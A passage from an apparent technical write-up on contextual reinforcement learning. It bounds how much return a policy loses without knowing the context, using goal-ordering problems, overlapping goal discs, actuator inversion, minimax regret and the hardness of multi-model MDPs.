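If some goals are more likely than others, the average return of a context-unaware policy becomes

$$\bar V^{\pi} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i\,\gamma^{t_i},$$

and the order in which it visits the goals matters. Suppose that four goals lie at the corners of a regular tetrahedron, so that each is 50 steps from the other three, and that the agent starts in the middle. One goal has a probability of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the ratio is 0.82 if the agent visits the likely goal first, but 0.35 if it visits that goal last. As the distances grow, the ratio for the best order tends to 0.7, the largest of the four probabilities. Equal probabilities, which the theorem assumes, are the hardest case for goals equally far from the start.

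When the distances to the goals differ, the agent must weigh them against the probability of each goal. In the earlier grid example, the left-first policy had the higher average return because the goal was on the left in 80% of episodes. If the goal were on the left in about 71.5% of episodes, the two orders would be equally good. Just below that, it would be better to try the nearer cell on the right first, even though the goal would still be more likely to be on the left.

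With more goals, this becomes what Blum and colleagues call the discounted-reward travelling salesman problem. Each site $v$ on a map has a prize $\pi_v$, and a path that first reaches the site at time $t_v$ collects $\pi_v\gamma^{t_v}$. The aim is to find the path from a given start that collects the largest total. If the prize at each site is the probability that the goal is there, this total exactly equals the average return of a context-unaware policy that follows the path, provided the goals are so small that it doesn't matter where the agent enters them and the agent never needs to retrace its steps.

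Blum and colleagues' algorithm relies on what they call the excess, which is the length of the agent's path to a site minus the length of the shortest route there. When the goal is hidden, the excess is the delay caused by not knowing the context. A context-unaware policy that reaches goal $i$ with an excess of $e_i$ steps earns $\gamma^{e_i}$ times what a context-aware policy earns in that context.

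They also prove that the best path collects most of its total while the excess is still small. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward loses half its value every 69 steps. Sites reached with an excess of more than 69 steps contribute at most half of the path's total, and those with an excess of more than 138 steps at most a quarter. If the late sites contributed more than that, the agent could collect more by skipping the earlier ones and going straight to the late ones. The last goals on a long tour therefore add little to the average return, although the policy does very badly in the contexts where they apply.

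Finding the best order is hard in general. Zahavy, Hasidim and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that has the optimal policy for each of $n$ tasks, which differ only in their reward, and wants to collect all the rewards in one episode. Trying every order means comparing $n!$ tours. They note that the problem is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing even 99.5% of the best total. The problem is easier if all the rewards lie on a line, because the agent's next target is always the nearest remaining one on its left or right, so a program has to consider only about $n^2$ situations.

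For general maps, the algorithm of Blum and colleagues guarantees about 0.148 of the best tour's total. *Discounted Reward TSP* (Farbstein and Levin, 2018) raised this to 0.193. Both guarantees are relative to the best possible tour, which may itself earn only $1/N$ of what a context-aware policy earns.

Simple rules for choosing the next goal have weaker guarantees. Zahavy and colleagues show that always going to the nearest remaining reward secures at least $1/n$ of the best total. This holds because no tour can reach any reward sooner than the agent reaches the nearest one, so each of the $n$ rewards is worth at most as much as the first one the agent collects. They also prove that no deterministic rule that uses only distances from the agent's current position can guarantee more than $24/n$. In their counterexample, all the rewards are equally far from the start, but half of them are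 close to one another. The rule can't distinguish that half from the rest, so in the worst case the agent visits it last.

Going to the most likely goal first can fail for a similar reason. Suppose one goal has probability 0.3 and is 50 steps to the left. Seven others have probability 0.1 each and are in a row on the right, at distances of 50, 52, ..., 62 steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, visiting the left goal first gives a ratio of 0.56, while visiting the row first gives 0.78.

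Robots that look for household objects face the same choice. *Retrospective Open-Vocabulary Memory for Long-Term Object Search* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) estimates from earlier visits where an object usually is, then sends the robot to the view that covers the most probability per unit of cost. This rule minimises the expected cost of finding the object if the possible locations are mutually exclusive and the cost of each view is fixed. A moving robot's travel costs depend on where it is, so the paper uses the rule only as a heuristic and recomputes it after every look. After a failed look, the robot gives less weight to the surfaces it saw, especially those it saw well. The goal discs are the extreme case, in which one look shows for certain whether the goal is there.

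If $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that the whole tour is short compared with $1/(1-\gamma)$, then $\gamma^{t}$ is roughly $1-(1-\gamma)t$, so the best order is approximately the one that minimises the expected time to find the goal. When the goals are equally likely, finding this order is the pathwise search or travelling repairperson problem, in which the aim is to minimise the sum of first-visit times. According to Griesbach, Hommelsheim and Klimm (2026), in *Approximation Algorithms for Discounted Graph Search with Norm Objectives*, this problem is NP-hard even on trees with weighted edges. The best known efficient algorithm for general maps guarantees a sum at most 3.59 times the minimum. For goals in Euclidean space, as in the theorem, efficient algorithms can get as close to the minimum as desired.

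## Overlapping goals: when one policy serves them all

A context-unaware policy can do well when goals lie close together. Part (ii) of Theorem A.5 by Beukman and colleagues states that if the goals are discs of equal size whose centres are all less than one radius apart, some context-unaware policy earns more than $\gamma^{\tau}$ times the average return of a context-aware one. Here $\tau$ is again the number of steps needed to cross one radius. Unlike the bound for distant goals, this guarantee doesn't depend on the number of goals, and it holds from every starting state.

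The policy moves the agent straight to a point that lies in all the discs. Any goal centre is such a point, because it is less than one radius from every other centre. By the time the agent arrives, it must have entered the right disc, whichever one that is. The policy needs no memory, because the direction to a fixed point depends only on the agent's position.

### The detour is shorter than one radius

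The published proof justifies the factor $\gamma^{\tau}$ by arguing that the common point is at most one radius from the centre closest to the agent, so the agent takes at most $\tau$ unnecessary steps. The conclusion is right, but the argument skips a step. Let $X$ be the distance from the agent to the centre of the actual goal and $r$ the radius of the disc. The shortest route into the disc has length $X-r$. The common point may be on the far side of the disc, almost $X+r$ away, so walking all the way there could take nearly $2\tau$ steps too many.

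The agent doesn't have to walk that far, because the episode ends at the edge of the disc. A line from the agent through the disc crosses its edge twice, and the product of the two distances is $X^2-r^2$ for every such line. The nearer crossing is therefore at most $\sqrt{X^2-r^2}$ away, and it is exactly that far when the line only grazes the disc. The detour is thus at most

$$\sqrt{X^2-r^2}-(X-r) \;<\; X-(X-r) \;=\; r.$$

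For a radius of 20 steps, the detour is at most 10 steps if the agent starts 25 steps from the centre, 18 if it starts 100 steps away, and 19.8 if it starts 1,000 steps away. If the agent can shorten its last step to land on the common point, the difference between the two routes is still at most $\tau$ after rounding to whole steps, because the radius is a whole number of steps.

The theorem's bound is "more than" $\gamma^{\tau}$, but its proof only shows "at least" $\gamma^{\tau}$. We can prove the strict bound by having the agent head for one of the goal centres. It then takes no detour in that goal's context and loses at most a factor of $\gamma^{\tau}$ in the others, so the average is strictly above $\gamma^{\tau}$.

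### Large goals and the choice of target

The guarantee depends on how large the goals are compared with the discount horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 steps for $\gamma = 0.99$. The table's middle column gives the theorem's guarantee, and the last column gives a stronger guarantee for a well-chosen target.

| Steps per radius ($\tau$) | Any common point ($\gamma^{\tau}$) | Well-chosen common point |
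|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.83 |

When the radius is as long as the horizon, the theorem guarantees little. With only two goals, the guaranteed 0.37 is less than the 0.5 that the agent can get by going straight to one goal and ignoring the other.

The figure is so low because it has to cover policies that head for a badly placed target. Suppose 99 of 100 equally likely goals have almost the same centre, and the policy heads for the centre of the remaining goal, which is nearly one radius to the side of the others. If the agent comes from far away, its path may only graze the other 99 discs, and the ratio is then close to $\gamma^{\tau}$. A policy that headed for the 99 centres instead would lose almost nothing.

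A better target is the centre of the smallest circle that encloses all the goal centres. Let $\rho$ be the radius of this circle. The agent's line of travel passes each goal centre at some distance $h \le \rho$ and enters the disc after

$$\sqrt{X^2-h^2}-\sqrt{r^2-h^2} \;\le\; X-\sqrt{r^2-h^2}.$$

Subtracting the shortest route, $X-r$, leaves a detour of at most $r-\sqrt{r^2-\rho^2}$. By Jung's theorem (1901), points in the plane that are less than $r$ apart have an enclosing circle of radius at most $r/\sqrt{3}$, so the detour is at most $0.18r$. Rounding this up to whole steps gives the last column of the table. This refinement is not in the paper by Beukman and colleagues. It weakens the effect of large goals but doesn't remove it, and for a radius of 1,000 steps the guarantee is only 0.16.

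### How close the goals have to be

The detour argument only requires the discs to share a point, so their centres don't have to be less than one radius apart. By Jung's theorem, discs in the plane share a point whenever their centres are less than $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ radii apart. The limit for balls in three dimensions is 1.63 radii, and it falls towards 1.41 as the number of dimensions grows.

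Three goals at the corners of an equilateral triangle show why the limit in the plane can't be higher. If each goal has a radius of 20 steps, all three discs share a point when the centres are 34 steps apart. At 36 steps, each pair of discs still overlaps, but no point lies in all three. The three-action example had the same structure.

For discs, however, it is enough to check three at a time. If every three discs in a set share a point, then all of them do, by Helly's theorem (cited in *Stabbing Pairwise Intersecting Disks by Four Points*, Carmi, Katz and Morin, 2018). This shortcut doesn't work for contexts in general, as the example with $n$ contexts and $n$ actions showed.

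Whether pairwise overlap guarantees a common point also depends on the shape of the goals. It does if each goal is a box that allows a fixed tolerance in each coordinate, as Dumitrescu and Jiang (2009) note in *Piercing translates and homothets of a convex body*. With long, thin goals, pairwise overlap guarantees much less. A hundred narrow strips can all cross one another without any three sharing a point, so the agent would have to visit at least 50 points to touch them all.

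A single policy can do almost as well as a context-aware one even when the goals have no point in common. In the triangle with sides of 36 steps, suppose the agent starts in the middle, less than one step outside each disc. It can enter the overlap of two discs after two steps, then turn round and enter the third disc on step five. A context-aware policy needs one step in every context. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and equally likely goals, the ratio is 0.98.

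### Goals on the same route

One policy can serve disjoint goals without loss if they lie on one shortest route. Examples are the goals two and six cells to the right of the start on the grid, and single-cell goals at +5 and +10 on a line if the agent starts at 0. Benad and colleagues define overlap by regret instead of location, so they would call these contexts overlapping.

Common points and common routes both limit the detour, or excess in the terms of Blum and colleagues. If one path reaches every goal with an excess of at most $e$ steps, it keeps at least a share $\gamma^{e}$ of the attainable return in every context, and therefore also on average:

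$$\alpha^{\pi} \ge \gamma^{e}.$$

For the goals at +5 and +10, $e$ is zero, and for discs with a common point it is at most $\tau$. The formula doesn't include the distances between the goals.

But the guarantee for a common route depends on the starting state. If the agent starts at +7 instead, the two goals are on opposite sides of it. A policy without memory can't turn back on a line, so it reaches only one of them, and its ratio is about 0.5 if they are equally likely. Discs with a common point don't have this problem, because the agent can head for that point from anywhere.

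Two goals may also share only the first part of a route. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) measures this with worst-case distinctiveness, the length of the longest opening sequence that plans for two goals have in common. The paper uses the measure to redesign environments so that an observer can tell early on which goal an agent is pursuing. In its example, the agent can move up four times without revealing its goal. If the shared opening belongs to an optimal plan for each goal, an agent that doesn't know the context can also follow it without loss. It needs the context only when the plans diverge, and doesn't need it if they stay the same until the nearer goal.

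### Clusters of goals

In many sets of goals, some goals are close together and others are far apart. For example, a delivery robot may serve a hundred addresses in four villages. Theorem A.5 doesn't cover such cases. The bounds below extend its two parts and are not a published result.

Let $K$ be the smallest number of points that touch every goal, in the sense that each disc contains at least one of them. Assign each goal to one of the points in its disc, which divides the goals into $K$ clusters. As with single contexts, at least one cluster contributes $\bar V^{*}/K$ or more to the best attainable average $\bar V^{*}$. A policy that heads for the common point of that cluster keeps at least $\gamma^{\tau}$ of this contribution. The best context-unaware policy therefore has a ratio of at least

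$$\frac{\gamma^{\tau}}{K}.$$

This holds from every starting state and for any probabilities of the goals.

For an upper bound, suppose that the clusters are equally likely, that every disc is $\beta$ steps from the start, and that discs in different clusters are at least $g$ steps apart. Each new cluster then costs the agent at least $g$ further steps, whether it contains one goal or fifty, so the calculation for distant goals applies with clusters in place of goals. For a deterministic policy, the ratio is at most

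$$\frac{1}{K}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{Kg}}{1-\gamma^{g}}.$$

Neither bound contains the number of goals, $N$. The following table shows both bounds for 100 goals with a radius of 5 steps, clusters 500 steps apart and $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Clusters ($K$) | Goals per cluster | At least | At most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.095 | 0.101 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 |

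With four clusters, the best context-unaware policy earns about a quarter of the attainable return. Adding a thousand goals, split equally among the four clusters, would not change either bound.

Clusters also make the order of visits easier to plan. If the clusters are small compared with the distances between them, the agent can treat each one as a single site whose prize is the total probability of its goals. The discounted-reward travelling salesman problem of Blum and colleagues then has $K$ sites instead of $N$. With four clusters, the agent has only 24 orders to compare.

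### When the number of clusters overstates the loss

The lower bound is loose when one cluster is much more likely than the others. Suppose 97 of 100 equally likely goals share a point and the other three are isolated, so $K = 4$. If all the goals are equally far from the start and have a radius of 5 steps, heading for the large cluster gives a ratio of at least $0.97 \times 0.95 \approx 0.92$, far above the guaranteed 0.24.

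The bound is also loose when the $K$ points are close together. Equal discs that all overlap in pairs may need three points, as Dumitrescu and Jiang report, so the formula guarantees only a third of $\gamma^{\tau}$. But the agent can reach all of these discs with a short tour. Their centres are less than $2r$ apart, so by Jung's theorem they fit into a circle of radius $1.155r$. Every disc therefore comes within $0.155r$ of the middle of that circle. The agent can enter every disc by walking to the circle of radius $0.155r$ around the same middle and following it once round, a loop of length $0.97r$.

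This tour is at most $3r$ longer than the shortest route to the right goal, so the ratio is at least $\gamma^{3\tau}$, apart from rounding to whole steps. For a radius of 20 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 0.55, whereas $\gamma^{\tau}/3$ is 0.27. If the goals fall into $M$ groups and all the discs within each group overlap in pairs, then by the same reasoning the ratio is at least $\gamma^{3\tau}/M$. This guarantee is sometimes better because $M$ can be smaller than $K$.

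Goals that don't overlap are easier to count. Let $\nu$ be the largest number of mutually disjoint discs in the set. Since one point can't lie in two disjoint discs, $K$ is at least $\nu$. Dumitrescu and Jiang prove that $K$ is at most $4\nu-1$ for equal discs in the plane.

Their proof builds on a simple procedure:

1. Pick the disc with the highest centre. Every disc that overlaps it has a centre less than $2r$ away and no higher, so that centre lies in the lower half of a disc of radius $2r$.
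2. Cover this half-disc with four discs of radius $r$. The centres of these four discs touch all the goals that overlap the chosen one.
3. Remove those goals along with the chosen one, and repeat until none are left.

The chosen discs are mutually disjoint, so the procedure ends after at most $\nu$ rounds and uses at most $4\nu$ points. The theorem lowers this bound to $4\nu-1$, so a context-unaware policy can always achieve a ratio of at least $\gamma^{\tau}/(4\nu-1)$. $K$ can be several times larger than $\nu$, since for every $\nu$ there are sets of equal discs that need $3\nu$ points.

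Goals of different sizes need slightly more points. The detour argument still works, because it uses only the radius of the disc the agent is trying to enter, so $\tau$ must now refer to the largest goal. If every two discs overlap, four points are always enough, and Carmi and colleagues give an algorithm that finds them in time proportional to the number of discs. The smallest known example that needs all four points has ten discs. For discs of any size, Dumitrescu and Jiang prove that $K$ is at most $7\nu-3$.

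## Contexts that change the effect of actions

The bounds for distant and overlapping goals assume that actions work the same way in every context, but most experiments keep the goal fixed and vary the dynamics. Beukman and colleagues use a change of coordinates to turn one goal under many dynamics into many goals under one dynamics. The two problems are equivalent for context-aware policies, but for context-unaware policies only if the policy's input changes along with the coordinates. Someone who overlooks this condition can greatly overstate the loss.

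### From many dynamics to many goals

Suppose the agent starts at the origin and context $i$ rotates the effect of every action by a matrix $C_i$:

$$s' = s + C_i a.$$

The goal is a disc of radius $r$ around a fixed point $g$. Multiplying by the inverse matrix and writing $x = C_i^{-1}s$ gives

$$x' = x + a.$$

In these coordinates, an action has the same effect in every context. Since rotations preserve distances, $s$ is within $r$ of $g$ exactly when $x$ is within $r$ of $C_i^{-1}g$. So the goal is still a disc of radius $r$, but its centre now depends on the context.

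For example, let the controls be normal in one context and rotated by 180 degrees in the other, so that

$$C_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_2 = \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the goal is a disc with a radius of 10 steps centred at $(25,0)$, its centre in the new coordinates is $(25,0)$ in the first context and $(-25,0)$ in the second. This is the earlier example of two discs whose centres are 50 steps apart. With $\gamma = 0.99$, visiting one disc and then the other gave a ratio of 0.86, and the corrected bound was 0.87.

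Moving the goal can represent a context's effect on actions only if the matrix $C_i$ is invertible. It has no inverse if, for example, a broken motor makes all sideways commands ineffective. The matrix must also preserve the goal's size and shape. Doubling the strength of both motors makes the goal half as wide as well as half as far away, and doubling only one turns the disc into an ellipse. Theorem A.5 covers neither case, because it assumes discs of equal size. Rotations and reflections meet both requirements. For instance, swapping the two control channels is a reflection that moves the goal from $(25,0)$ to $(0,25)$.

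The agent also has to start at the centre of the rotation, or its starting point will differ between contexts in the new coordinates. Starting there makes all the goals equally far away, which was an extra assumption in the bound for distant goals.

### What the policy has to see

The new coordinate $x$ is the sum of all the commands the agent has given so far, so an agent that navigates by adding up its commands can compute $x$ without knowing the context. An agent that reads its actual position $s$ would need $C_i$ to work out $x$. In the new coordinates, its policy $\pi(s)$ becomes $\pi(C_i x)$, which depends on the context, so Theorem A.5 doesn't apply to it.

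Such a policy can do much better than the theorem suggests. Suppose it commands "right" at the start and at each later point that an agent with normal controls visits on the straight line to the goal. With normal controls, the agent arrives after 16 steps. With reversed controls, the first command moves the agent one step left, to a point it never visits with normal controls. From there, the policy can give reversed commands that lead the agent back along a slightly different line and into the goal on step 18. The ratio is $(1+0.99^{2})/2 \approx 0.99$, far above 0.87. The policy needs neither memory nor access to the context because the agent's position reveals the context after one step.

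This policy relies on exact positions, so noise could make it fail. For smaller rotations, it is enough to always command a step towards the goal from the current position, which is more robust. If the controls are rotated by $\theta$, each step brings the agent closer by roughly $\cos\theta$ of a step. At 60 degrees, the agent needs about 32 steps instead of 16. At 90 degrees it makes no progress, and beyond that it moves away from the goal. An agent that only adds up its commands can't correct its course, and the two goal discs in its coordinates stop sharing a point at 47 degrees.

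### Actuator inversion

In actuator inversion, the same command has opposite effects in two contexts. Benad and colleagues compare it to borrowing a laptop whose trackpad scrolls the other way. Their Definition A.10 assumes that the opposite $-a$ of every action $a$ is also available. The context $c$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the transition probabilities are

$$P^{c}(s' \mid s,a) = P(s' \mid s, c\cdot a),$$

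where $P$ describes the normal dynamics. The 180-degree rotation is a special case, but the definition also covers systems with momentum, such as a cart balancing a pole.

Inversion alone doesn't create a conflict. If the agent earns a reward for leaving its starting point in any direction, the same command works in both contexts. Benad and colleagues therefore focus on tasks in which the best action changes sign with the context.

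Their Lemma A.11 concerns policies without memory that may choose at random. For such a policy $\pi$, let $-\pi$ be the policy that takes action $-a$ whenever $\pi$ would take $a$. The lemma assumes that

$$V_{-1}^{\pi} = V_{+1}^{-\pi},$$

which is reasonable, because following $\pi$ with reversed controls produces the same movements as following $-\pi$ with normal ones. (The reward must not depend on the sign of the command.) The main condition is that there is a number $\Delta$ such that, for every context-unaware policy,

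$$V_{+1}^{\pi} + V_{+1}^{-\pi} \le 2\Delta.$$

The lemma concludes that no such policy can average more than $\Delta$ when the two contexts are equally likely. The proof takes one line:

$$\bar V^{\pi} = \tfrac12\left(V_{+1}^{\pi}+V_{-1}^{\pi}\right) = \tfrac12\left(V_{+1}^{\pi}+V_{+1}^{-\pi}\right) \le \Delta.$$

The lemma's main condition already contains its conclusion. By the symmetry assumption, $V_{+1}^{-\pi}$ is the policy's return with reversed controls, so the condition requires the returns in the two contexts to add up to at most $2\Delta$. The hard part is showing that this holds for a particular task with a small $\Delta$, and the lemma does not do that. It does show that the question can be studied with normal controls alone, by comparing each policy with its negation.

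$\Delta$ can't be very small if returns are never negative. The optimal policy for normal controls earns $V^{*}$, and its negation earns at least zero, so $\Delta$ is at least $V^{*}/2$. The same lower bound of one half applies to any two equally likely contexts. Benad and colleagues point out that domain randomisation must fail if $\Delta$ is small compared with the best return in each context, but without penalties the lemma can't be used to prove a loss of more than half.

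They also state that the condition holds for reaching a goal with inverted controls. On a line of cells, it does hold with $\Delta = V^{*}/2$ for deterministic policies, because such policies can't turn back and so reach the goal in at most one of the two contexts.

But in the plane, the agent can go around. The policy in the example above earns $0.99^{16} \approx 0.851$ with normal controls, and its negation earns $0.99^{18} \approx 0.835$. $\Delta$ must therefore be at least 0.843, while the best attainable return is 0.851, so the lemma rules out almost nothing. The condition is more plausible for balancing a pole, because the pole keeps returning to the same angles in both contexts, and a push that steadies it in one context speeds up its fall in the other.

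Domain randomisation failed in Benad and colleagues' point-mass task with inverted controls. The lemma doesn't settle whether training missed a better context-unaware policy or no such policy existed.

Whether two contexts conflict may also depend on whether the agent must raise or lower a quantity. In another of Benad and colleagues' tasks, the agent must keep a number $x$ near zero, and an action $a$ changes $x$ at the rate $c_1a + c_2a^2$. They argue that the sign of $c_1$ determines the direction of the required action, which is true for small actions but not always for large ones. For example, in the contexts $(c_1,c_2) = (1,-5)$ and $(-1,-5)$, the action $a = 0.5$ changes $x$ at rates of $-0.75$ and $-1.75$, so it lowers $x$ in both. To raise $x$, the agent needs an action between 0 and 0.2 in the first context and between $-0.2$ and 0 in the second. The two contexts therefore conflict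 when $x$ is too low, but one action can make progress in both when $x$ is too high.

### How much regret is unavoidable

Under Benad and colleagues' Definition A.8, contexts already count as non-overlapping if any normalised regret is unavoidable, however small. The more useful quantity is its size, the smallest achievable worst-case regret,

$$\epsilon^{*} = \min_{\pi}\max_{c}\left(\tilde V_c^{*}-\tilde V_c^{\pi}\right),$$

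where $\tilde V$ is the return after rescaling. This is also the quantity that Beukman and colleagues start from in their work on T-shaped mazes.

In a one-step task, an agent pushes a puck towards a target one metre away. A push of strength $a$ moves a puck of mass $m$ by $a/m$ metres, and the score is 1 minus the squared distance from the target, with return bounds of 0 and 1. If the agent knows the mass, it pushes with strength $m$ and scores 1. If it only knows that the mass is between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$, its best push is $1-\delta^2$. The puck then misses by $\delta$ at each extreme, so $\epsilon^{*} = \delta^2$, which grows with the range of possible masses. Choosing the push at random doesn't help, because the average of several pushes scores at least as well as the expected score of a random choice among them.

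| What varies | Best common push | Smallest worst-case regret $\epsilon^{*}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mass, by up to 5% | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| Mass, by up to 20% | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Mass, by up to 50% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Direction of the push | 0 | 1 |

Definition A.8 puts all four rows in the same category. The agent loses only 0.25% of its score when the mass varies by 5%, but when the push is reversed, the best it can do is leave the puck where it is.

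Benad and colleagues label their own tasks differently, counting changes in mass and friction, or in gravity and motor strength, as overlapping because a robust policy can often work across the whole range. In their point-mass tasks, the training masses vary by 50% either way. That much variation would lower the score in the puck task by a quarter, but an agent that can correct its course after each step may lose much less. These labels are sensible, but they don't follow from the definition. A threshold would make the labels and the definition agree, for example by calling a set overlapping if $\epsilon^{*}$ is at most 0.05. Reporting $\epsilon^{*}$ would be more informative, although it is hard to compute outside toy problems.

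The size of the unavoidable regret also affects what worst-case training can guarantee. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines the *irreducible regret* of a mix of contexts as the lowest average regret that any available policy can achieve on it. The paper proves that a policy with the smallest worst-case regret comes within $g$ of the best achievable average return in deployment, where $g$ is $\epsilon^{*}$ for the whole set of contexts minus the irreducible regret of the deployment mix.

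In the puck task, suppose training covers both directions and masses of 0.95 and 1.05, but the push is never reversed in deployment. The smallest worst-case regret over the training contexts is 1, which the agent achieves by not pushing. In deployment, using the same push for both masses would give an average regret of only about 0.0025. The gap $g$ is therefore almost 1, and the guarantee allows the agent to lose almost its whole score. A single severe conflict between training contexts can make the guarantee useless even for contexts that one policy could handle well.

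### Contexts that call for the same policy

*C-IDS* compares contexts by exchanging their optimal policies. Two contexts $i$ and $j$ are $\epsilon$-policy invariant if

$$V_i^{*}-V_i^{\pi_j^{*}} \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad V_j^{*}-V_j^{\pi_i^{*}} \le \epsilon,$$

where $\pi_i^{*}$ and $\pi_j^{*}$ are optimal in their own contexts. An agent that can't tell two such contexts apart loses at most $\epsilon$ by following either of these policies, so the smallest worst-case regret for the pair is also at most $\epsilon$.

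A high regret when the two policies are exchanged doesn't rule out a good common policy, because a compromise may do better than either. For pucks with masses of 0.95 and 1.05, using the heavy puck's push on the light one gives a regret of 0.011, while the best single push for both gives 0.0025. For masses of 0.5 and 1.5, the exchange gives a regret of 4 and the best single push gives 0.25. Exchanging policies also gives a regret of 4 when the contexts differ in the direction of the push, so this test can't distinguish that case from the larger difference in mass. But the best single push has a regret of 1 when the direction is reversed, compared with 0.25 for the two masses.

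The result can also depend on which optimal policy is chosen. In the earlier example, "right, then up" suits both goals, but "up, then right" suits only one.

*C-IDS* proposes removing one context from each $\epsilon$-policy invariant pair, but the errors from repeated removals can add up to a large one. Suppose eight pucks have masses from 1 to 1.95, each 10% heavier than the one before. Neighbouring pucks are $\epsilon$-policy invariant for $\epsilon = 0.01$. Removing the lightest remaining puck each time leaves only the heaviest, and the push meant for that puck makes the lightest one overshoot the target by 95%, a regret of 0.90. To prevent this, every removed context must be $\epsilon$-policy invariant with one that stays in the set.

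## Finding the best context-unaware policy and pricing the missing context

We could work out the best context-unaware policy by hand in the small examples so far, but in larger problems the difficulty of finding it depends on what the context changes. If only the rewards differ, averaging them gives one ordinary decision problem, but if the dynamics differ, finding the best policy is NP-hard. The return of the best policy also lets us calculate how much return would be worth giving up to learn the context before an episode starts.

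### Averaging the rewards

Suppose that the context affects neither the starting state, nor the transitions, nor when an episode ends. A context-unaware policy then visits the same states and takes the same actions, with the same probabilities, in every context. Its average value is therefore

$$\bar V^{\pi} = \sum_c p(c)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r^c(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \bar r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad \bar r = \sum_c p(c)\,r^c.$$

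The right-hand side is the value of $\pi$ in an ordinary MDP whose reward is the average $\bar r$. Any standard MDP method can solve this MDP, and its optimal policy is the best context-unaware policy.

In Painter and colleagues' example with two equally likely objectives, the first two actions each have an averaged reward of 2. The third action leads to a state where either choice has an averaged reward of 3. Solving the averaged problem therefore correctly selects the third action, and the best context-unaware policy earns 3.

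*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) expresses the same fact through state-action frequencies. The frequency $\mu^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. The return is the sum of $\mu^{\pi}(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all states and actions, so it is linear in the rewards.

Linearity also makes the worst case manageable. With $K$ contexts, the policy with the best worst-case return solves a linear program, a type of problem for which efficient algorithms exist:

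$$\max_{\mu,\,z}\; z \quad\text{subject to}\quad z \le \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r^{i}(s,a) \;\text{ for } i = 1,\dots,K,$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the frequencies that some policy can produce. To minimise worst-case regret instead, it is enough to subtract $V_i^{*}$ from the right-hand side of each constraint. The solution may be a policy that chooses at random.

### A penalty for the wrong goal

Let the goal on the grid be two cells to the left or two cells to the right of the start, with equal probability. The agent now receives +1 for entering the correct cell and −1 for entering the other, and the episode ends in both cases. The averaged reward in each cell is

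$$\tfrac12(+1)+\tfrac12(-1) = 0.$$

Every context-unaware policy therefore averages zero, while a context-aware policy earns 0.81, so the optimality ratio is 0 even with only two goals. Without penalties, the best context-unaware policy's ratio could not fall below one half.

The policies still differ in their worst-case regret. A policy that walks to the left cell has a regret of 1.62 when the goal is on the right, while a policy that avoids both cells has a regret of 0.81 in either context.

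The policy can recover some of the return when the odds are unequal. If the goal is on the left in 80% of episodes, the averaged reward in the left cell is 0.6, and going there gives a ratio of 0.6. With equal odds and a penalty of −2, the averaged reward is −0.5 in both cells, so the best policy avoids both and its ratio is still 0.

### Why ending the episode on success breaks the shortcut

In the goal tasks of Beukman and colleagues, the episode ends only when the agent enters the correct goal. Entering the same cell can therefore end the episode in one context but not in another, so the distribution of the agent's path depends on the context. Formally, the end of an episode is a transition to a final state, so these contexts change the dynamics as well as the reward.

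The earlier grid example shows what goes wrong. The goal was six cells to the left in 80% of episodes and two cells to the right in the rest, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Averaging gives a reward of 0.8 for entering the left cell and 0.2 for entering the right one. If the episode never ends, the best plan is to walk left and then step in and out of the left cell forever, for a total of

$$0.8\left(0.9^{6}+0.9^{8}+0.9^{10}+\dots\right) \approx 2.24.$$

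No policy can earn more than 1 in the real task. This plan earns 0.425 there because it never goes to the right cell. The left-first policy earns 0.462 because it continues to the right cell along the neighbouring row, arriving on step 16. Ending the averaged episode at whichever cell the agent enters first doesn't help, because the averaged problem then gives no reward for continuing to the other cell.

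A correct version would pay for each cell only on the first visit, which leads back to the NP-hard discounted-reward travelling salesman problem.

### One policy for several models

Operations researchers study contexts with different dynamics as multi-model Markov decision processes. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton introduced these in *Multi-model Markov decision processes* (2021) for decisions where several data sources disagree. Each source has its own transition probabilities, rewards and weight, and the aim is to find one policy with the highest weighted average return. This is a CMDP whose context probabilities are the weights. In a case study of blood pressure and cholesterol treatment, Steimle and colleagues used the model to combine conflicting published models of cardiovascular risk.

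Averaging the transition probabilities across contexts and solving the resulting MDP can give the wrong policy. Suppose an agent can take a safe reward of 0.4 or give it up to try for a reward of 1 behind two gates. Both gates open in one context and stay shut in the other. If the contexts are equally likely, trying the gates yields 0.5 on average, so the agent should try them. The averaged model, however, in effect redraws the context at each gate. Each gate then opens with probability one half, so the agent gets through both with probability one quarter, and the policy that solves this model takes the safe reward.

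Grand-Clément traces the difference to the formula for a policy's value, which requires inverting a matrix that contains the transition probabilities, so the value is generally not linear in those probabilities. Efficient methods for the worst case over uncertain dynamics usually assume *rectangularity*, which means that the transitions in each state can vary independently of those in other states. Contexts violate this assumption because each context fixes the transitions in all states together. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proves that maximising the worst-case return is NP-hard without rectangularity, focusing on problems with only two sets of transition probabilities.

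Averaging the models may still be close to optimal when the models are similar, according to Steimle et al. (2021) in *Decomposition methods for solving Markov decision processes with multiple models*. As the models' parameters vary more, solving the full problem tends to bring a larger gain but also takes longer.

### From logic puzzles to contexts

Brown (2022), in *Learning in Multi-Player Stochastic Games*, shows that the full problem is hard by translating 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, into a set of contexts. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true". The question is whether some assignment of truth values satisfies every clause. The translation works as follows:

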